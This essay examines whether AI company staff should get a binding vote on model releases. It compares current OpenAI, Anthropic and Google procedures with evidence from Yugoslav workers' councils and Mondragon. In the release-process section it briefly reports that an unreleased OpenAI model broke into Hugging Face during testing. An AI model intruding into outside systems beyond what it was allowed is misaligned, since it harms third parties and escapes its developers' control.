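# Giving AI company staff a binding vote on model releases: what worker self-management shows about safety

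## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and what a binding staff vote would change

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks, including some the developer did not foresee. When a company finishes a model, it must decide whether to make it available outside the company, hold it back, or limit who gets it and with what safeguards. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes this release decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make it. Google's published framework does not name the decision-maker. Under the companies' published rules, the engineers and researchers who built and tested the model have no vote.

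A binding vote would give staff a say in releases. Management could not lawfully override the result, whereas it can ignore advice, petitions and protests. The case for such a vote largely assumes that the people who work on a model know its faults better than executives do and have less to gain from releasing it, but either assumption may be false.

No AI company is known to have tried such a vote, but worker self-management has a long record. In a self-managed firm, the workers hold final authority, directly or through bodies they elect. Yugoslavia ran most of its industry this way for decades, and the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country still operate this way. Those firms made things like refrigerators and machine tools, and their workers did not have to consider whether a product might help a stranger build a weapon, so each comparison with AI companies has to consider how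 far their experience applies.

### From test results to a release

The steps are easiest to follow at OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers that could cause "severe harm": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Staff first run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it do dangerous things. If the model reaches a level that OpenAI labels High, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain with them in place.

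Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. It sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release the model.

A company can release a model gradually or with restrictions, so a staff vote would need a more precise question than "release or not?" OpenAI lists identity checks, limits on use and a gradual increase in the number of users among its possible safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows low-risk releases, for example to a small number of trusted testers, without the usual full assessment of dangerous capabilities if an internal body accepts the remaining risk.

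OpenAI's Astra model is an example of this process. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra in August 2026 after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, one step above High. By September 1, the company had run more tests and settled the question. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating led to a demand for stronger safeguards.

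A release vote would also leave out much of what a company does with a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and only external deployment is a release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was unreleased at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did the damage during testing, when nobody was proposing to release it, so a release vote would have come too late.

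### Who has the last word in late 2026

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says leadership may act without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. In court testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled two formal requests by the committee to delay models. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, and may report suspected breaches of the framework.

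OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which, by Constantin's account, dates from December 2023. It still rated Astra under the framework in September. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document on legal duties in California and the European Union, where it says the framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two people decide whether to release a model. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, in-house experts write a Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. Both then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member designated to oversee the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it.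 The policy's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for what happens if they disagree.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, usually hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, though it also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A vote tied to the reports would therefore be a vote on the company's general direction, and some models would be released between votes.

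Anthropic does more than OpenAI to help staff find out about safety problems and object to them. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a lightly redacted one. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep employees from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 it gave staff an informal way to ask whether something might violate the policy, and it made the change public in March (Anthropic, 2026). The two officers can still go ahead with a release if staff object.

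Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, publishes the least about who decides. Under version 3.1 of its framework, dated April 17, 2026, a model that has reached one of the listed danger levels goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not say who makes up that function. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance lists legal, compliance and safety reviews but mentions no role for ordinary employees in them. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin".

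Executives decide with advice from specialists and, at two of the companies, with a board that can sometimes intervene, so the usual shorthand for the present system, "executives alone", is a little unfair. The specialists may not be fully independent, though. According to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), one weakness in the first version of OpenAI's framework was that the chief executive controlled who sat on the advisory group, while the board depended on that group for the information it would need to overrule the chief executive. Under the 2025 version, leadership still appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the testing, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin,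 2026).

Caputo proposes protecting the specialists by having the board ratify their appointments, safeguarding them against dismissal, and giving them funding that does not depend on the company's growth. This is a serious alternative to a staff vote because it would strengthen the people who already study the risks without requiring hundreds of other employees to form a view on biological weapons.

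Companies without a staff vote sometimes hold models back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Any claim for a staff vote has to be measured against the holds that already happen without one.

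### The ladder of employee power

Employees can have more or less power over a decision, and it helps to set the possibilities out as rungs.

| Rung | What employees can do | Applied to a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn what management knows and plans | Staff read the test results and the risk report |
| Consultation | Give an opinion that management must hear | Staff comment before the chief executive decides |
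| Veto | Refuse consent | Staff can stop a release that executives propose, but cannot order one |
| Shared decision | Vote alongside owners or managers | Staff representatives hold some of the votes on the body that decides |
| Full self-management | Decide, directly or through people they elect | Staff or their elected council choose between release and hold, and can replace the executives |

Workers have the most power in a worker cooperative, a firm that they own and in which each normally has one vote regardless of capital stake. Even there, members usually elect a board and leave most product decisions to managers. Codetermination, the legal right of employees to share decisions with owners, gives workers an intermediate level of power. In Germany, an elected employee body called a works council can refuse consent on some matters, and employee representatives fill up to half the seats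 on the supervisory boards of large companies. A union bargains over pay and conditions and can call a strike, which gives it more leverage than consultation but less than a veto. It seldom has a formal vote on what the firm sells.

OpenAI's employees can get information, but they have to ask for it. Anthropic's employees are partly consulted, since the company seeks their criticism of the Risk Report and passes it upward. *Researchers United*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, proposes that AI staff press for a representative on the board and for works councils that advise executives. These changes would still leave staff with a mostly advisory role. A veto is the lowest level of participation at which staff can settle a release against executives' wishes. Higher levels do not always give them more power, because a single staff representative on a board of nine can be outvoted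 every time, while staff with a veto can block a release without anyone else's support.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their frameworks voluntarily and can amend them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides. A staff vote that existed only as a clause in such a framework would not be binding, because the people it constrained could remove it.

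Some arguments for giving staff a binding vote do not depend on safety. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), argued that if democracy is right for the state, it is right for firms too, because managers also make decisions that bind the people under them. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes employers as governments whose subjects have very little say over the rules they live under, and denies that the freedom to quit makes up for this. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017) that workers invest their labour in a firm as shareholders invest money, and proposes that each group have its own chamber, with decisions requiring the agreement of both. These arguments concern who deserves a say, so someone persuaded by them can favour a staff vote even if it makes releases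 no safer. One difficulty is that people outside the company whom a model could harm also have a stake in its release, and a staff vote gives them no say.

### Unsafe releases and needless holds

A company deciding whether to release a model can make two errors. It can release a model that it should have held (an unsafe release), or hold a model that was safe enough to release (a needless hold). A company that released nothing would have no unsafe releases, so a test of staff votes has to count both errors. It should measure whether a staff vote lowers the rate of unsafe releases compared with a decision by executives alone, and how many needless holds it adds.

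To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose 10 of 100 finished models are unsafe. Executives deciding alone release 4 of the unsafe models and needlessly hold 5 of the 90 safe ones. With a staff vote, the company releases 2 unsafe models and needlessly holds 15 safe ones. The vote prevents 2 unsafe releases but adds 10 needless holds, which is worthwhile if an unsafe release harms society more than five times as much as a needless hold. The ratio is surely far higher than five for a model that might help start an epidemic, but it may not be for one that might give bad tax advice.

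Staff could produce such a change in two quite different ways. They might have another release threshold, the probability of serious harm above which a decision-maker prefers to hold. Let *p* be the probability that the model does serious harm, *B* what the decision-maker gains by releasing a harmless model, and *H* what the decision-maker loses if the model does harm. Holding counts as zero. Releasing is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, and the decision-maker prefers to hold when

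*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 99, the threshold is 1 percent. If a person feels only a tenth of the loss because the rest falls on outsiders, their *H* is 9.9, and they vote to hold the release only when the risk exceeds about 9 percent. Two people who agree on every number in the test results can therefore vote differently.

Or staff might have a better estimate of *p*, which would be more valuable. A lower threshold means fewer unsafe releases but more needless holds, whereas a better estimate can reduce both errors. The Brookings commentary makes both claims for AI staff, saying that they "may spot risks and flaws before leaders do" and that they have less incentive to maximise the value of company stock. Its author says that conversations with people at several AI companies confirmed the thrust of the piece. That is a reason to take the claims seriously, but they are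 not based on a comparison of staff's decisions with leaders' decisions.

How much authority staff hold also matters. If staff have a veto and executives judge releases as they did before, each release needs two approvals, so the veto cannot increase unsafe releases or reduce needless holds. That guarantee may not hold if executives start approving doubtful models because they expect staff to catch them. Full self-management offers no such guarantee, because staff could release a model that executives would have held. Had Anthropic's employees held final authority in November 2026, they could have voted either for or against the pause.

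People will also disagree about which models a company should have held back. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the world could become less safe because the least careful companies would set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, subject to conditions, and Google considers what other public models can already do. By this reasoning, a dangerous model may add so little to the existing danger that holding it back is pointless. An employee who looks at the model's own risk and an executive who looks at the added risk could both be applying their standards correctly, so a fair test has to choose one standard and judge both people by it.

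Even then, the direct test would be very hard to run. If a company withholds a model, nobody finds out whether it would have harmed the public. Giving a few testers access provides some evidence, but they are unlikely to include a terrorist. A year without harm after a release doesn't show that the decision was sound either, since a company can take a bad risk and be lucky. The harms that matter most are rare, so it could take decades of releases to tell a good decision rule from a lucky one. Workplace injuries, pollution and faulty products are common enough to count, and some of the firms responsible for them gave their workers real power.

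## Yugoslav workers' councils: legal powers and actual influence

Yugoslavia was the only country to organise its whole economy by law around worker self-management. From 1950 until the reforms of 1989, elected workers' councils had a legal right to run the country's factories, mines and railways. For anyone considering a staff vote on AI releases, the most useful part of this history is a three-year study in which observers sat in on council meetings and recorded whose proposals were accepted. The study examined influence and did not establish whether the decisions harmed anyone.

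### The 1950 law and its later changes

Before 1950, Yugoslav government ministries set each enterprise's production, allocated its raw materials, fixed its prices and wages, and took its profits and losses into the state budget. On June 27, 1950, the National Assembly passed a law that gave workers the right to manage their enterprises and share in the income, while the enterprises remained the property of the nation.

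The International Labour Office's *Workers' Management in Yugoslavia* (1962) describes in detail how self-management was organised, although it relies on Yugoslav sources and deliberately passes no judgement on the system. Everyone employed in an enterprise belonged to its "work collective", which elected the workers' council. The council settled general policy, including production, investment, prices and the division of income, and elected a board of management to carry it out. Three-quarters of the board's members had to be workers directly engaged in production. The director, who headed the enterprise, sat on the board but could not chair it, and answered to the elected bodies.

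On paper, the councils had full self-management, which goes well beyond a veto over releases. In the 1950s, though, they decided much less than the law implied. The local municipality or the republic appointed the director, who could veto the council's decisions. The government kept most choices about capital and output because it wanted fast industrial growth and more jobs in the poorer regions. *Self-Management and Requirements for Social Property* gives examples of what was left to the workers, such as relative wages within a total the central government had already fixed. The same paper counts hiring and firing managers among the workers' rights, so accounts differ on how far directors depended on their councils.

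Historians also disagree with the official story of why the councils existed. In *Workers' Self-Management in the 'Yugoslav Road to Socialism'*, Unkovski-Korica (2011) argues from party archives that the leadership introduced them to reverse a mass mobilisation that had followed the break with Stalin in 1948. In *Workers' Self-Management in Tito's Yugoslavia Revisited*, Jakir asks whether the system was a way for the party to give up some control to keep power longer. A push for a vote by AI staff would differ in coming from below. But if executives agreed to one, they would probably have a large part in designing it, and might well prefer a design that left their own position intact.

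In the mid-1960s, the government introduced market reforms that gave firms more freedom to make their own decisions and exposed them to more foreign competition. The councils of the late 1960s therefore had more at stake than those of the 1950s.

The 1974 constitution and the Associated Labour Act of 1976 divided large enterprises into smaller units, each with its own council, and had the units settle their dealings with one another through negotiated agreements. Some questions went to a referendum of the workforce. These reforms brought formal decisions closer to the shop floor but also created a great deal of procedure. According to *Democracy without empowerment* (Lynn, Mulej and Jurse, 2002), firms developed a "thinking tank" and a separate "working tank", and self-management was an empty formality by the 1980s.

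### From a proposal to a vote

In the late 1960s, the workers' council at Rade Končar, a large electrical company in Zagreb, set production plans and decided on investments, as Rebernjak explains in *From Paperwork to Mechanized Administration*. If engineers wanted a new production line, for example, the decision belonged to the council.

Proposals reached the workers' council late in the decision process. In *Distribucija participacije u procesu donošenja odluka na temama vezanim uz ekonomsko poslovanje* (1972), the Zagreb sociologist Josip Obradović divides a decision into three stages. First, the company's specialist departments prepared a proposal, in contact with the managers concerned. The council then discussed it and voted, and managers carried out the result. The law reserved only the discussion and vote for the workers' representatives.

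At the meeting, specialists who attended as part of their job explained the problem and the possible solutions. The chair usually put forward the departments' draft. Council members could ask questions, object or propose something else before the vote. In the 20 companies that Obradović studied, non-members did 62 percent of the talking about internal economic questions, a category that included investment.

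Members who wanted to challenge the plan had to work from the company's own reports. Rebernjak describes these as slow, inaccurate and overly complex, and notes that critics often blamed them for the inefficiency of self-management. Končar hoped that computers would help. A staff council at an AI company would similarly have to rely on test results and a risk report written by in-house specialists. It could refuse a release it did not understand, but to argue that the tests had missed something, its members would need time, access to the model and probably their own specialists.

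Even after a favourable vote, the workers might not get their production line. According to an early account in New Left Review, the authorities took part of investment policy out of the enterprises' control. Firms also needed bank credit, and the commune, the unit of local government, supervised how they divided their income. Investors and suppliers of computing power could similarly limit the choices of an AI company's staff, for instance through contracts based on a model being on sale by a certain date.

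### Who spoke, who proposed and whose proposals passed

Most earlier research on influence in Yugoslav firms had relied on questionnaires. By Obradović's account, Bogdan Kavčič surveyed 92 enterprises in Slovenia and found that respondents saw influence as concentrated at the top and expected nothing else. Janez Jerovšek and Stane Možina compared successful and unsuccessful enterprises and found much the same hierarchy in both. Obradović accepted that these perceptions probably partly reflected reality. But he pointed out that unskilled workers often could not know who had influence, and that people were not always candid in such surveys, so he decided to have observers watch the meetings instead.

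After a six-month trial in four companies around Zagreb in 1966, the main study began with 24 companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Macedonia and Serbia. Four observers left their companies during the study. In the other 20 companies, an observer followed the meetings of the central workers' council for three years, until December 1969. The observers were psychologists or sociologists already on the company's staff, because an outsider would not have known who was speaking.

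They recorded how often and for how long each participant spoke, how often the person explained a problem or answered a question, how many original proposals the person made, and how many of those the council adopted. Over three years, 1,825 participants talked for about 880 hours and made 4,416 proposals, of which 2,736 passed.

*Participacija* (1974), a later article by Obradović, combines the results for all 15 categories of business the councils discussed, from export markets to housing. The groups in the table overlap, so a university-educated manager who belonged to the ruling party, the League of Communists, counts in three rows.

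| Group | Share of workforce | Share of speaking time | Share of adopted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-educated | 6% | 58% | 43% |
| Secondary-educated | 11% | 22% | 38% |
| Highly skilled workers | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Skilled, semi-skilled and unskilled workers | 67% | 7% | 7% |
| Managers of all ranks | 8% | 74% | 71% |
| Members of the League of Communists | 13% | 74% | 79% |

Ordinary production workers made up two-thirds of the workforce but had little influence on the decisions of the workers' council, which was meant to give them power. The highly skilled workers ranked just above them had influence roughly in proportion to their numbers.

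Elected council members also had surprisingly little success with their proposals. Leaving aside the chair, they made 36 percent of all proposals but only 22 percent of those that passed. People outside the council, mostly managers and specialists, made 41 percent of the successful proposals, and the chair made the remaining 37 percent. Together with the totals, these shares imply that the councils adopted practically every proposal from the chair, about 61 percent of those from non-members, and only about 38 percent of those from their own ordinary members.

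Obradović concluded that the chair was usually passing on what the specialist departments had written, because the same person could hardly have been the company's top expert on both foreign markets and pay scales. That seems right, and it matters for the design of a staff vote because whoever drafts the motion has a large advantage even if every voter is free to reject it.

These figures have limits. A member who said nothing in a meeting still had a vote at the end of it. Managers may have dropped plans that they expected the council to refuse, which would have given workers some influence that observers could not record. Many companies also had councils at department level, where production workers may have spoken more freely. The companies were not a random sample. Each employed a psychologist or sociologist, and management let that person take notes, so these companies probably had larger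 specialist departments than most.

The observers saw only the middle stage of each decision, and managers were presumably even stronger in preparing proposals beforehand and carrying them out afterwards. But Obradović warned against too bleak a reading, because workers in most other countries had no formal right to take part in decisions and probably had even less influence than Yugoslav workers.

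### Did managers win because they knew more?

Managers and specialists may have had more influence because they understood the business better and the other members sensibly followed their advice. If that was all that happened, the councils were working reasonably well. Employees at an AI company who know little about biological weapons likewise ought to give weight to colleagues who do.

In Obradović's breakdown by subject, directors and heads of central departments made up 0.6 percent of the workforce but took 63 percent of the speaking time on markets, a subject that called for specialist knowledge. Some theorists who doubted that workers could take part in technical or commercial decisions had proposed pay as the natural subject for them, because everyone has an interest in it and can form an opinion without specialist knowledge.

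Managers made 84 percent of the successful proposals on pay, compared with 72 percent on market questions. Skilled, semi-skilled and unskilled workers made 5 percent of the successful pay proposals. Obradović found a correlation of 0.994 between rank and participation in pay decisions, which surprised him so much that he repeated the calculation several times. A correlation that high is hard to believe in data of this kind. The percentages are a safer guide, and they also show that higher-ranked staff had more influence over pay. He concluded that the managers were defending the interests of their own groups, and probably their personal interests as well.

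So superior knowledge is at best part of the explanation, because rank counted for a lot even where knowledge should have mattered least. Rank could also sway the vote at an AI company that gave its staff one, particularly if people had to argue against their own managers in an open meeting.

There is also little sign that companies gained from being led so firmly from the top. Across the 20 companies, net income per employee was higher where the managers of individual plants took a more active part in the council (a correlation of 0.49) and lower where the central management did (−0.43). With so few companies, this could easily be a coincidence, or directors may talk more when a business is in trouble.

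Party membership is harder to interpret. According to New Left Review, League members held about a third of the seats on councils and boards, but in Obradović's companies they made more than three-quarters of the successful proposals. Obradović thought party officials might have used members to send instructions into the factory, or ambitious people might have joined the party to get promoted and then argued for their own departments. He considered the second explanation more likely for most decisions, since so many of the speakers were managers with a department to defend. He suspected more outside direction in mergers and other dealings between companies, where politicians had their own plans. AI companies have no equivalent of the League, so this part of the Yugoslav experience applies to them least.

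### When the workers said no

Production workers seem to have had more success stopping things than proposing them. The best example is from the end of the period at Borovo, a large maker of shoes and rubber goods in eastern Croatia. The research project "Who needs the enterprise?", in *Self-management*, reconstructs what happened there from the factory newspaper.

In 1988 Borovo was in crisis, and its managers wanted to reorganise the company and pay people more according to their work. A new agreement on dividing income and labour costs had to go to a referendum, where it failed twice. In December the newspaper announced that another vote on the agreement was unnecessary because new laws would soon change the rules. A referendum on the reorganisation did pass late that year, after an enormous effort by the trade unions, the directors and local politicians.

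In a referendum, unlike in the council meetings that Obradović studied, every worker votes on one question and can do so without making a speech in front of the director. His findings are therefore a better guide to a staff council than to a ballot of all staff. The Borovo referendums suggest that a ballot can stop management, at least for a while. They also suggest that managers can get around it by repeating the vote until it passes, and that legislators can remove the requirement to hold one.

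Early in 1988, members of the Borovo council complained that orders from above often overturned their decisions. When the workers went on strike that summer, they formed a strike committee to negotiate with management and temporarily suspended the self-management bodies. By the end of the year, council meetings frequently lacked a quorum. Similarly, in surveys twenty years earlier, Obradović had found that workers who served on management bodies were happier with their pay and conditions than their colleagues but more alienated from their work. He attributed this to disappointed hopes. If executives regularly got around a staff vote on model releases, few staff might bother to take part.

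In 1989 new laws reduced the council's role to a yearly review of results. That autumn a Borovo factory director moved some days of paid holiday from the Day of the Republic to around New Year, saying foreign buyers needed the change. The workforce was part Croat and part Serb, and their Catholic and Orthodox Christmases fall on opposite sides of New Year. The workers' delegates objected that the new dates would favour one group or the other and divide people at a time of rising nationalism. The director heard their objections but made the change anyway, as the new laws allowed.

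The delegates had good reason to worry, because within two years Croats and Serbs were fighting in and around the town. The holiday calendar did not cause the fighting, but the workers' representatives had raised a social danger that the director treated as less important than orders, which counts in favour of giving employees a say. It is less clear that they would have spoken up for people far away, since the danger they saw was to themselves and their neighbours.

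### Accidents, pollution and defective products

The evidence above does not show whether factories with workers' councils injured fewer people, polluted less or sold fewer dangerous products than conventional ones, which would be much more useful to know. Obradović compared participation with income per employee and did not measure harm. The International Labour Office covered safety and medical services at work, but it did not set out to compare the system with others.

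Obradović's list of subjects hints at what the councils discussed. Eight economists and psychologists sorted three years of council business into its 15 categories. Physical working conditions appear under the organisation of work, product inspection under technical matters, and product quality as a question of competing in the market. The list has no entry for pollution or danger to the public. The councils may have discussed these matters under another heading or under "miscellaneous", but evidently not regularly enough for them to need their own entry.

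A proper comparison would need injury or pollution rates from firms with similar products and equipment, some with councils and some without. Yugoslavia is a poor place to find one because the reform covered nearly the whole economy outside farming and handicrafts, leaving no large conventional factories for comparison. Comparing a Yugoslav factory with an Austrian one would confuse the council's effect with differences in machinery, training and record-keeping. According to New Left Review, nearly half of Yugoslav workers still lived and worked part-time on their own land, which could itself have affected how often tired or inexperienced people got hurt.

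Even good accident figures would not show what production workers would have chosen if they had really been in control, because managers made most of the successful proposals. A low or high accident rate might instead reflect the choices of managers who had to face a council. Yugoslavia therefore offers no basis for predicting whether a staff vote would lead to fewer unsafe releases or more needless holds.

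### Would a vote of engineers be different?

A supporter of a staff vote at an AI company could reply that Yugoslav production workers had little schooling, whereas the people who build AI models have plenty. The councils' experience would then count against giving every employee a vote, but not against giving technical staff one.

More educated people tended to have more influence in every subject that Obradović examined, especially in market questions, where specialist knowledge mattered most. Engineers and researchers can read a set of test results with some understanding, while many employees in sales or recruitment would have to rely on someone else's summary. A vote of all staff would therefore depend more on whoever wrote that summary than a vote of technical staff would.

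The results by department are less encouraging for engineers. On the most likely reading of Obradović's figures, top management and the central administration (departments such as finance, personnel, law and planning) together made up about 11 percent of the workforce, but did half of the talking and made 41 percent of the successful proposals. The technology departments, made up mainly of engineers and technicians, had 5.8 percent of the workforce and made only 6.5 percent of the successful proposals. Research staff were 3.3 percent of the workforce and made only 1.3 percent of the successful proposals.

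Most of the specialists who dominated the councils did not design the products. Some of the powerful managers had probably trained as engineers, and the figures do not show how much of their influence came from their training and how much from their rank. But an engineer or researcher without a management post had far less influence than a director.

Who leads the discussion may depend on the subject of the decision. Obradović expected engineers to be most active on technical and production questions. A release decision is partly technical, since it depends on what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, but it also involves revenue, competitors and legal risk. If the company presents a release mainly as a business question, the Yugoslav pattern suggests that senior managers and the finance and legal departments will lead the discussion, even when most voters are engineers.

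Limiting the vote to technical staff would exclude the finance and legal departments but still include the heads of research and engineering, who decide their subordinates' projects and promotions. A secret ballot would help limit their influence. Letting staff commission their own report on a model would also help, because Yugoslav council members could vote against a plan but rarely had the means to prepare a better one. Caputo's proposal to protect safety specialists from dismissal addresses part of the same problem and could be combined with a staff vote.

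## Mondragon: how worker-owners vote, and on what

Five former students of a technical college founded the first Mondragon cooperative in 1956, guided by a priest, José María Arizmendiarrieta. The group now makes car parts, machine tools and bicycles, and runs a supermarket chain, a bank and a university. No government imposed self-management on the cooperatives, and unlike Yugoslav workers, their members own their firms and lose money when those firms fail.

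Mondragon's worker-owners also use their votes. At Fagor Electrodomésticos, an appliance maker that was for decades the largest industrial cooperative in the world, members voted down management's pay proposals, and managers learned not to put certain questions to them. Mondragon is therefore better evidence than Yugoslavia of how people use a binding vote, although the recorded votes concern pay, jobs and company purchases rather than product safety.

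### Who elects whom

Each cooperative governs itself through the same four bodies. The table is based on Fagor's, as described in *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives* (Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2020).

| Body | Who chooses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| General assembly | All members belong, with one vote each | Votes on the yearly business plan, the use of profits, and mergers and acquisitions; admits and expels members; elects the governing council |
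| Governing council | The assembly elects 12 members for four years | Appoints and oversees senior managers; prepares the yearly plan; sets job grades |
| Management | The governing council appoints it | Runs the business |
| Social council | Members elect 40 to 60 people from their factories and departments | Takes complaints about pay, schedules and safety at work to management; passes information down |

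Any member could in principle stand for the governing council, but in practice the sitting council proposed half the candidates and the social council proposed the rest. Basque law allowed Fagor to add as many as three outside experts to the governing council, but Fagor never did.

New members pay in capital. Each year, the cooperative adds part of its profit to members' personal capital accounts, or deducts part of any loss from them. Members can normally withdraw the money only when they leave or retire, so they have both their savings and their jobs at stake in the same firm, much like AI company staff who hold shares.

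A congress of representatives from the individual cooperatives, which first met in 1987, sets common policy for them. A general council of executives runs the group's central affairs. The cooperatives share part of their profits and find jobs for one another's surplus members, but each can leave the group, as Irizar and Ampo did in 2008.

### Members and non-members

Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025* gives an average workforce of 71,415, and Orain's *Mondragon Corporation sales increased to 11,322 million euros in 2025* (2026) gives a year-end figure of 72,761. The annual report does not separate members from non-members. LagunAro, the group's social insurance body for cooperative members, had 30,135 active members, which suggests that about two in five workers have a vote. The true share may be somewhat lower, because some cooperatives outside the group also use LagunAro.

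The share of workers who are members varies widely between businesses. The Eroski supermarket group employs over 28,200 people, of whom 8,336 are worker-members. In industry, 9,708 of 26,975 workers are at plants outside Spain, where the cooperatives have mostly operated through ordinary subsidiaries.

Mondragon made a profit of 618.8 million euros in 2025, and its industrial cooperatives made 73 percent of their sales abroad. Member control can evidently last for decades in competitive markets, so giving staff real power would not necessarily make an AI company fail. But the members who hold that power at Mondragon are now probably a minority of its workers.

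### What reaches a vote

Fagor's members voted on far more than the law required, including their own pay. In 2005 they approved the purchase of the French appliance maker Brandt with 82 percent in favour. A manager remembered the same percentage for the purchase of the Polish firm Wrozamet in 1999, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. In 2006 the members rejected a proposal to cut their Christmas bonus by a quarter. In November 2008, with the company in serious trouble, they voted 1,262 to 1,149 to accept a cut.

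Turnout depended heavily on the question. At the ordinary assembly in May 2008, 671 of 2,718 working members voted, or about 25 percent. Six months later, 89 percent voted on the bonus. Some interviewees told Basterretxea and colleagues that members used to sign in at assemblies and leave before the debate. They also recalled investments worth millions passing with little discussion while trivial matters caused long arguments.

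If AI staff behaved the same way, many would vote on a release that affected the value of their shares, and perhaps few would vote on a technical dispute about safeguards. They would at least be voting on their own work, which most of them understand better than an appliance worker understands the finances of a French competitor.

Managers normally decided which products to design and sell. Members' interests still affected those decisions, because most voters worked in the Basque factories. One manager recalled that the marketing staff would define a product range to suit the market and then be told that "the San Andrés plant needs to be fed".

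Mondragon members are not known to have voted on whether to launch a particular product or whether it was safe. Basterretxea and colleagues read Fagor's internal reports and interviewed 30 people, but describe no such vote. They were investigating a bankruptcy, however, so they might not have mentioned one. Members may well have approved some launches as part of a yearly business plan that included new models.

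Fagor launched the Innova refrigerator in 2003, and over the next three years customers returned 30 percent of the units sold because of quality problems that the company found hard to fix. Member control did not prevent a bad launch, but there is no sign that anyone asked the members about it, and the quality problems were not necessarily dangerous. Researchers have studied injury rates in worker-owned firms, but the workers in those firms may have a vote, unlike customers injured by a product. Mondragon's long survival does not by itself show that its products are safer than those of other companies.

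### Fagor and the bad news

Fagor paid 162 million euros for 90 percent of Brandt, which made it the fifth-largest appliance maker in Europe. After the purchase, Fagor's debts came to 81 percent of its assets. Managers had proposed the deal, and few members of the governing council could judge it. One member said someone in that position had to trust the chief executive. A manager estimated that until 2010 only four or five of the 12 council members knew enough to question the executives' plans.

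Fagor was already in difficulty when it bought Brandt. Its share of the Spanish market fell from 24.7 percent in 2000 to 18.4 percent in 2007, and its refrigerator business lost 14.5 million euros in 2004 alone. Managers and the social council both knew about the losses. But the refrigerator plant employed at least 600 members, and managers were sure the assembly would refuse to close it, so they never asked. A member of the social council admitted pressing the governing council by threatening to defend those jobs before the assembly, where they expected to win.

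After the 2006 assembly rejected the pay cuts, the chief executive either resigned or was dismissed (accounts differ), and the president of the social council claimed credit for the departure. The whole governing council resigned a year later. Fagor had four chief executives between 2006 and 2013, and the later ones tended to avoid conflict by leaving unwelcome proposals off the agenda.

Then Spain's property market collapsed, and people fitted fewer new kitchens. Fagor's sales fell by a third between 2007 and 2012, while Asian competitors pushed prices down. By the end of 2012 its debts were 97 percent of its assets.

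The other cooperatives tried hard to save the appliance maker. *Inter-cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* (Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, 2018) counts 300 million euros in shareholdings, loans and guarantees from the group's common funds. Members of neighbouring cooperatives in the Fagor group took pay cuts of around 10 percent to match those at the appliance maker. In May 2013 the congress approved a special fund to back another loan of 70 million euros.

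That autumn Fagor asked the group for more money. It needed 170 million euros to avoid bankruptcy, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2013), an outlet hostile to the cooperative's leaders. The group's general council decided unanimously to stop funding the company. It said further money would not guarantee Fagor's future and the company no longer met the needs of the market. The group's bank could not rescue Fagor either, because regulators had forbidden the bank to favour Mondragon firms and limited how much it could lend them. Fagor filed for bankruptcy in November.

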